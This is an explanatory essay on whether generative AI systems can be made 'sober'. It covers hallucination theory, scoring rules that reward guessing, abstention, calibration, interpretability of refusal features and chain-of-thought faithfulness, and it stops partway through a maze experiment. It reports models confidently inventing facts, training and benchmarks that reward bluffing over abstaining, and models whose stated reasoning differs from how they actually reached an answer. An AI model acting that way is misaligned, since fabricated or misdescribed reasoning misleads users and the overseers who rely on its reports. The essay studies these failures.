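# Can an AI system be "sober"? Checking and constraining what generative models say

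## What does it mean to call an AI system sober?

Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous collections of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do "agents", which take actions through other software. The models are useful because the likely continuation of a question is often its correct answer. But they sometimes produce invented court cases or wrong totals in equally fluent, assured prose. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

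Calling an AI system sober means that what it asserts or does depends on a check that can reject it. The word is a metaphor with no standard technical definition. *The hype is so loud we can’t appreciate the magic* (Breunig, 2024) uses "sober AI" in a largely unrelated sense, to mean modest products for narrow problems, sold without grand promises. The way a model produces text explains why someone would need to add a check.

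### One token at a time

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In a version cut down to four candidate words, the network gives each word a raw score u: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

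p(word) = exp(u of that word) / sum of exp(u) over all the words

This gives 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the response.

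Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" is likely because the training text contains a great deal about Darwin, and after "Charles" the likely token is "Darwin". The answer is true, but its truth played no part in the calculation. If the training texts had consistently credited the book to Alfred Russel Wallace, the same calculation would have produced his name. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model learns to supply. The same training can teach it some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is", a fact about Virginia Woolf from "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and a stereotype from "The professor said that", if "he" usually follows.

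Lowering a model's temperature makes its text more predictable but not more accurate, although the setting can look like a control for caution. Temperature is a number by which the program divides the scores before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. If the most probable continuation is false, lowering the temperature makes the model almost certain to produce it.

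After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by rewarding some responses over others. Some of those rewards track truth. In mathematics, for instance, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Other rewards track truth loosely. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an item from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses that asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred response asserts that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Both kinds of reward change which sentences are probable, and so how often a probable sentence is false, but even better training does not add a step at which the system could stop a false sentence before producing it.

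### Saying yes and saying no

The philosopher and psychologist William James wrote in *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), "Sobriety diminishes, discriminates, and says no; drunkenness expands, unites, and says yes." A bare language model resembles the drunk mind in this description, since it produces a continuation for any opening. James's next example, nitrous oxide, fits even better. He reported that people who inhale it feel that profound truths are opening up to them, and that this feeling persists even if the words that survive the trance turn out to be "the veriest nonsense".

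James suspected that intoxicated states had some metaphysical significance, and he wrote without much affection of the sober hour's "cold facts and dry criticisms." Some of his reservations about sobriety apply to machines too, because a system has to propose something before it can reject it. A system that never proposed anything it had not already established would be poor at drafting a letter and hopeless at finding a new proof.

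In 2019, it was up to readers to reject nonsense in AI-generated text. OpenAI had just published samples from GPT-2, an early language model, and the writer Sarah Constantin noticed that they looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In a mock news story, unicorns named after their distinctive horn had four horns. In a fantasy battle scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. Her conclusion was mostly about people. Readers who aren't concentrating don't test whether sentences make sense together, so they accept text that has the right style.

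This observation covered only a few acquaintances and a handful of samples that OpenAI had picked, so we can't infer from it what share of readers such text would fool. Part of the essay is also out of date. Constantin thought explicit reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of the time. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes, that models trained on automatically checkable tasks had developed strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

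The worry about readers has held up better. Breunig cites a complaint by Alex Cranz of The Verge that Google's 2024 product demonstrations displayed the advice to "check responses for accuracy" in tiny grey type, which leaves all the checking to the user. Concentrating is no longer enough to catch the errors. Readers could spot GPT-2's mistakes because they contradicted each other on the page, but an invented precedent with believable parties, a court and a year contains no such contradiction, and a lawyer could read the sentence ten times without learning that the case does not exist.

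In December 2023, Karpathy wrote that hallucination is in some sense all that language models do: "They are dream machines" (quoted in Willison, 2023). In his account, a prompt starts the dream, and the result is usually useful. People call it hallucination only when the result is false, although the process is the same. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* describes how he placed a language model at one end of a scale, as "100% dreaming", and a search engine at the other. The search engine does not dream at all, so it can only return what already exists.

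At the end of the post, Karpathy says that the language model has no hallucination problem, but the assistant developers build around it does, and that this needs fixing. Abram Demski quotes this passage in *Dream, Truth, & Good*, a proposal to build dreaming, truth and good behaviour as separate layers. According to The Decoder, Karpathy's remedies included retrieving documents, checking several samples for inconsistencies, and using tools. If he is right about where the problem lies, sobriety is a property of whole systems, and we can't say whether a particular model is sober until someone specifies what surrounds it.

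### A working definition

In an AI system that checks its output, the generator proposes text, code or actions, and the checker, also called a verifier, accepts or rejects them. The system is sober when its assertions and actions depend on a check that can veto them, the check responds to truth rather than plausibility, and a failed check leads to silence or a stated doubt.

A system has a veto only if some part of it can withhold an answer whatever the generator produces. A printed warning doesn't provide this, and neither does giving the model a calculator by itself. Jurafsky and Martin explain that an agent uses a tool by generating a token that stands for the action, so the calculator runs only if the model happens to sample that token. The result then comes back as more text for the model to continue. In practice this makes the right answer much more likely, but the system can still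 print a different number.

Plausibility, in the second condition, means how likely a text is given the texts a model was trained on. A check can be strict, automatic and unaffected by persuasive wording without testing whether a response is true. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a test of instruction-following. The prompt asks whether the government made up the moon landing as propaganda, and requires the response to contain one of three exact phrases: "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." A program verifies that one of the phrases is there, so all three answers pass.

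As for the third condition, a check can fail in two ways. It may reject the draft, or it may reach no verdict because a database is offline or the question is outside its range. Designers are perhaps more likely to overlook the second case. If a system releases its draft whenever the checker is unavailable, the veto applies only when the checker is working. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

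A system that never answers anything meets all three conditions, so the quality of the checker matters as well as its presence. Logicians and computer scientists call a checker sound if it never accepts something wrong by its own standard, and complete if it never rejects something right by that standard. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The choice of standard also matters, because a sound checker guarantees only what it checks.

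### Three claims from a legal assistant

Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant, and a client asks it what an unpaid debt is worth and what will happen in court. The assistant answers that $10,000 at 5% compound interest for three years comes to $11,576.25, cites a precedent in the client's favour, and predicts that the dispute will settle.

The sum is the easy one to check. A few lines of ordinary code multiply 10,000 by 1.05 three times, giving 10,500, then 11,025, then 11,576.25. The code would have rejected a draft that gave $11,500, the figure for simple interest, even though it looks just as reasonable. For this question the checker is both sound and complete, but it checks only the arithmetic. Whether the contract sets the rate at 5%, and whether the interest compounds at all, must be checked against the contract itself.

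Checking the precedent requires information from outside the text. A lookup in a database of court decisions can establish whether the case exists, but a database with gaps will also reject some real cases, so this checker is not complete. The court must also have held what the assistant attributes to it, and to establish that, a person or another program has to read the decision and compare. Checkers of this sort pass some wrong citations and reject some right ones, but they can still be useful. Suppose 80 of every 100 citations in the assistant's drafts are right, and the checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then passes 76 right citations and 2 wrong ones. The share of wrong citations among those the client sees falls from 20% to about 2.6%, but the checker withholds 22 citations, 4 of which are right.

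There is no outcome yet to compare the forecast with. However, someone can examine the assistant's calibration over many earlier cases, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the disputes to which it gave a 70% chance of settling did settle. Jurafsky and Martin list poor calibration among the remaining limitations of language models, so nobody should assume a good record. Even a good record could not show that this forecast is true, but it could justify rejecting the flat statement that the case "will settle". A sober assistant would then give a probability and the cases behind it, or leave the forecast out.

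This order of difficulty matches a remark Karpathy made in November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy argued that the best predictor of whether a neural network can learn a task well is now whether the task is verifiable, which requires that the network can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward for each. A network can practice compound interest calculations this way millions of times an hour, but a lawsuit often takes years, and no one can rerun it to see how often it settles.

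## Why do language models state plausible falsehoods, and can they learn to abstain?

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, are easy to check against a record, but a network can't work them out if its training text never mentioned them, however much it practises. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

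Kalai and his co-authors, three of them then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, give two reasons why language models state plausible falsehoods. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes some falsehoods statistically unavoidable. The tests developers use to compare finished models also reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

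### From writing to classifying

The argument about pretraining starts from a task called Is-It-Valid, which is easier than generating text. A classifier receives a mixture of texts, half valid and half random errors, and has to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier by computing each text's probability and accepting the text if that probability is above a threshold. The theorem states that a model that does badly at this task must also generate errors.

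Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Call the model's chance of writing an error err, and its error rate as a classifier err_iiv. With the threshold at 1/|E|,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It covers all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model writes one of these texts and how often one of them turns up in the source of its training text.

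Suppose, for example, that the training text never gives Mia's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, but valid texts make up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, which rounds to 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

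The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A wrong text that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The valid texts that the classifier rejects are ones the model writes with a probability below 1/|E|. A calibrated model must give all the texts below this threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training source. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

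Kalai and colleagues assume that the set of plausible texts is finite and that the training source contains no errors. The second assumption favours the model, since real text contains many mistakes. They assume nothing about the network, or about whether it generates text one word at a time. Their version for questions and answers also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as those questions appear in the training text. They admit this is unrealistic, but expect the model to make more errors when the assumption doesn't hold.

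The theorem has no force when there are about as many right answers as wrong ones, as with true-or-false questions. For multiple choice the researchers prove a separate bound, on the assumption that each question has exactly one right answer and the model can't abstain:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here C is the smallest number of options on any question, and opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could reach. The paper's example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Models that process text as tokens instead of letters have similar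 trouble counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

A model can avoid the main theorem's lower bound on errors only if δ is large. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to one because it puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

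### Facts that appear only once

To predict how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, the researchers use the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. By this estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on her list.

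The same reasoning applies to training text. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from it, and a calibrated model will invent most of those. The share of facts that appear once indicates how much the training text left out. Those facts needn't cause errors themselves, since a model can memorize them.

The formal version assumes that each question has a single correct answer, which chance picked independently of every other answer, and that there is only one way to write it. Each of the N training examples either gives the correct answer or abstains. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

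err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections matter for small collections. With a singleton rate of 20%, birthdays as the subject and a perfectly calibrated model, the floor is about 19% for a billion examples but under 8% for a million.

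The main step of the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats an answer missing from the training text as if it were drawn at random after training, since training can't depend on it. On average, no classifier can do better than a coin toss at recognizing that answer. The supplement also describes a calibrated algorithm that comes close to the floor. It memorizes every answer it sees, and on other questions it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

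In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to some training examples. Reweighting 312 examples, about 6% of the collection, halved hallucination in some cases, consistent with the trade-off between calibration and hallucination that the theorem predicts.

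The argument explains invented birthdays better than invented citations. Authors publicize their work, so most books and articles get several mentions online, and few should be singletons. Yet models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Their theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so the made-up references don't contradict it, but it doesn't explain them either.

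### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and they don't have to preserve its calibration when they do. Teaching the model the missing facts at this stage can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. But developers could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. The researchers' second claim is about why this hasn't happened more.

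Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none. Abstaining is therefore never the best response under this scoring, however unlikely a guess is to be right. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a "fair" response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains errors.

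Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last column uses a different scoring rule, which subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

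OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that in the company's own tests, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than a newer model (24% against 22%) but gave wrong answers much more often (75% against 26%).

This shows that the scoring favours guessing, but it's weaker evidence that the scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring to see whether it would guess less. Their account assumes that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, which is plausible because companies report the scores prominently. Human raters may also contribute. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare responses often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model, a network trained to imitate those raters, learns the same preference and passes it on to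 the language model.

### Putting a price on errors

The remedy is an old one from school exams: take points away for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. If the model is 60% confident, a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy the same guess is worth +0.6. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 even with the penalty. An examiner can get the same incentives by awarding 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

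Penalties of this kind also appear in earlier AI research. Kalai and colleagues add the idea that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Without it, a model has no instruction on how cautious to be. They also want developers to put these rubrics into the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA, using four leading models from late 2025 and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with this procedure.

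| Model | Plain accuracy, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1 point, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the procedure for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it based on the open rubric. Most of this reversal comes from penalising errors rather than from telling the model about the penalty. When a point is deducted for each error but the model isn't told, the procedure still raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Scores under the open rubric also improved when there was no penalty for errors, but in that case the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

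Stating the penalty changed how the models answered. GPT-5's score without the procedure rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty for an error. Instructions can also make models abstain less. With an instruction in the rubric to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. So current models can adjust how often they abstain, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero without the procedure, and would have done better by never answering.

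The researchers point out that an open rubric also differs from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, already runs a prominent benchmark that penalizes errors. It tests what a model can recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A web search can fill gaps, but a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, according to the launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model shouldn't search for "Multi Client Persistence" when a question about "MCP" clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol.

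The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining costs nothing. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

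Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads the current version of the test with 79% accuracy and a main score of 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is therefore around 57%. A model that knew only 10% of the answers and answered 8% of the rest wrongly would give fewer wrong answers, about 7 in 100, but be far less useful.

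Some other leading models guess far less often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the two lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

Capable models differ widely in how often they guess because knowing more facts and declining to guess are separate skills, and a developer can improve one without the other. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were less than five percentage points apart in accuracy, yet GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and o4-mini hardly any. A model that knows more may also find it harder to judge whether it can answer the remaining questions. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, but one that knows a little has to estimate its confidence on each question.

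Scores have improved quickly overall. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a score of only 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Today's score of 67 comes from a harder version of the test, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

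### Signals that a model doesn't know

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. There is good evidence that such a difference exists. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can estimate whether their own answers are right.

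In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features pushes the model towards declining to answer and is active by default when someone asks a question. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress this group. So the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

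The mechanism also misfires on its own. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall his papers. If so, the signal responds to familiarity, which is closer to plausibility than to truth. It would be least reliable for people and subjects that a model has often seen mentioned but knows little about.

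Training can make better use of such signals. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models give a confidence q along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when q equals p. At p = 0.6, reporting 60% scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.2. An honest report scores p² on average, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The researchers found that calibration improved with no loss of accuracy.

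A model trained this way still answers every question, so someone has to add a rule that withholds answers below a chosen confidence or deletes doubtful claims until the error rate is acceptable. Calibration alone doesn't prevent false statements. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. They treat the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every question, and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof is a diagonal argument. They list all possible models and all questions, then define a truth function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's,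 and so on. A computer can calculate this function by running each model to see which answer to avoid, and every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database to answer stored questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

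Both sides are right, because they count different things as hallucination. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure whenever a correct answer exists. Their theorem establishes that no model can be right about everything, whatever the truth is. It doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about ordinary questions, because the proof builds a truth function specifically to defeat each model. It also doesn't rule out a system that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

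OpenAI's reply establishes that a system can avoid confident falsehoods if it declines to answer enough questions. But the database system does this by checking each question against a fixed list, and a general-purpose model has no list of what it knows. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The practical question is how many answers a model must withhold to avoid falsehoods. On AA-Omniscience, even the most cautious models give a wrong answer to about one in 25 of the questions they don't get right.

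## How does reasoned output differ from convincing text?

An answer can be convincing, correct, or derived from steps that support it. These properties often go together, but each can occur without the other two.

A familiar problem with generative models is that they can produce convincing falsehoods. In October 2023, Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it had happened during a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, and that Major had emerged soaked but smiling while photographers took pictures.

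A correct answer can be a lucky guess. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that any "who invented" question in American history has a 10% chance of being about Thomas Edison. A student who knows no history and writes "Edison?" every time will be right about the phonograph. That answer is neither reasoned nor convincing, because no steps support it and the question mark shows that the student is guessing.

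Sound steps can also lead to an answer that is neither correct nor convincing. Suppose the legal assistant from the earlier example reads a contract with the interest rate mistyped as 50% instead of 5%. It correctly compounds $10,000 for three years at that rate and reports a debt of $33,750. The client can see at once that something is wrong.

The steps matter because they affect the next answer. The student who was right about the phonograph will be wrong about the cotton gin, but the assistant's method will give the right debt once someone corrects the contract.

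### Bullshit and epistemia

Some critics argue that language models only ever produce convincing text, and that any truth in it is a by-product. The best-known version of this argument calls the text "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In his account, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

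Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They argued that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, they come from developers who designed it to produce text that resembles a person's. Either way, they concluded, it is indifferent to truth, which they call "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and they suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce that too.

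ChatGPT's many true answers don't refute this argument, because good bullshit often contains some truth. Hicks and his co-authors also doubted that databases and calculators would solve the problem, since a model writes its query to a tool the same way it writes everything else. They relied on tests of GPT-4 from 2023, and tools have become much more useful since, but models still write their queries this way.

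Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. The nodes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the edges carry the probabilities of moving from one to the next. In their account, no step checks whether the text is true, and a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops. They argue that larger models have the same limitation, because scale improves the probability estimates but doesn't add a test of validity.

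"Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence" uses the term "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language takes the place of evaluation and gives the reader "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment." Search engines returned a list of documents for people to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer that doesn't show where the sources disagree.

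That is a fair description of what happens to readers, but the graph establishes less about models than Quattrociocchi and colleagues intend. A program that did exact arithmetic and printed the result one digit at a time, each with a probability of 100%, would also produce a walk on the graph, and it would always be right. The dispute is about how a system computes the probabilities, while the walk describes how it then draws tokens from them.

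Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that nothing inside the algorithm separates true continuations from false ones. This is correct for the final sampling step, but not obviously correct for the network that precedes it. Lindsey and colleagues traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond differently to Michael Jordan than to an invented name, which is roughly this kind of distinction in a crude form.

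### Guesses, jobs and species

Fisher agrees that the models resemble bullshitters, but she doesn't think they have to. She sees a difficulty in the Glasgow argument, because if a model has no mental states, it is unclear that it says anything at all, just as wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. Indifference sounds like an attitude, so she bases her definition on how the model works instead. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts without having assessed whether the content is true. A system that compared its drafts with outside sources before releasing them would no longer be doing this.

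This is close to the definition of sobriety but much easier to satisfy. Fisher doesn't require the sources to be reliable. By her definition, even a system that checked its drafts and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting. Her example shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system checks anything. In November 2023 she repeated the question about the pond, and ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts.

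Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the charge of bullshit more completely. He argues that the charge has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and presents evidence that the rhetoric is counterproductive in education.

Alexander disputes the idea that false answers reveal an alien, mindless process. He compares them to a student's guesses in an exam. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write that Edison invented it in 1910, and cite the historian John Smith. Almost nobody does, because a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. A model feels no embarrassment, and training rewards its correct guesses. Alexander therefore asks why models ever stop guessing, and answers that companies train them to after pretraining.

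This fits the evidence that common benchmarks reward guessing. It fits pretraining less well, because pretraining scores the model on the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident error lowers the score sharply. Alexander also claims that a model "knows" when it is guessing, and cites research in which features related to deception were active during hallucinations. In Lindsey and colleagues' example of Andrej Karpathy's papers, however, a familiar name seems to have switched off the model's default refusal. If that is right, the model had no signal that its answer was unlikely to be correct. So perhaps only some hallucinations are guesses in Alexander's sense.

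Even if Alexander is right, a guess is still an answer without support. His other essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, is the stronger reply to the critics. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander argues that training similarly selected networks for predicting tokens, which leaves open what computations they ended up using.

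His example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found that the network represents this count as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares it with other quantities by rotating the helix. The network is predicting the next token here, and it does so by measuring the length of the line.

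*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* extends the argument to medicine. In its example, a model has to fill in the next symptom in the case history of a bat farmer who came in with a cough. A weak model can put "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To keep improving on thousands of such histories, a network would at some point need something like a theory of the disease. The doctors who wrote the histories needed no such theory because they only had to record what happened.

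The argument is good, but it is about what training encourages, and a network may still answer a particular question from a shallow association. Researchers can test whether networks contain usable models of the world. AI systems have also now proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to attribute to a convincing style. So the claim that models *only* produce convincing text is too strong. It is still uncertain which answers rest on supporting steps, and whether the steps a model writes down are the ones that led to its answer.

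### When the steps are in the wrong maze

Many current models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Even when a reader can follow this text, it may not be direct evidence that the steps support the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In the usual training method, a model writes its intermediate text and an answer, and a program checks only the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole sequence more likely, so a muddled argument that ends in the right answer earns the same reward as a good one.

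There is also evidence that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did. According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic researchers found that Claude does arithmetic by running several approximate calculations in parallel, although it describes using the standard algorithm.

The obvious experiment is to change or remove the written steps and see how the answers change. The results are hard to interpret for large commercial models, because their reasoning can run to dozens of pages of ambiguous English and outsiders can't see what they trained on. Valmeekam and colleagues cite evaluations by Turpin, Lanham, Chen and others, which concluded that the steps look coherent but are not reliably correct. They point out that such studies depend on a person or another language model to judge what each step was supposed to mean.

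Valmeekam and colleagues, a group that includes the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, avoided this problem by using mazes. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model has to output a series of moves from a start cell to a goal. For the reasoning they used the record of a classic search algorithm called A*. It keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

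f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

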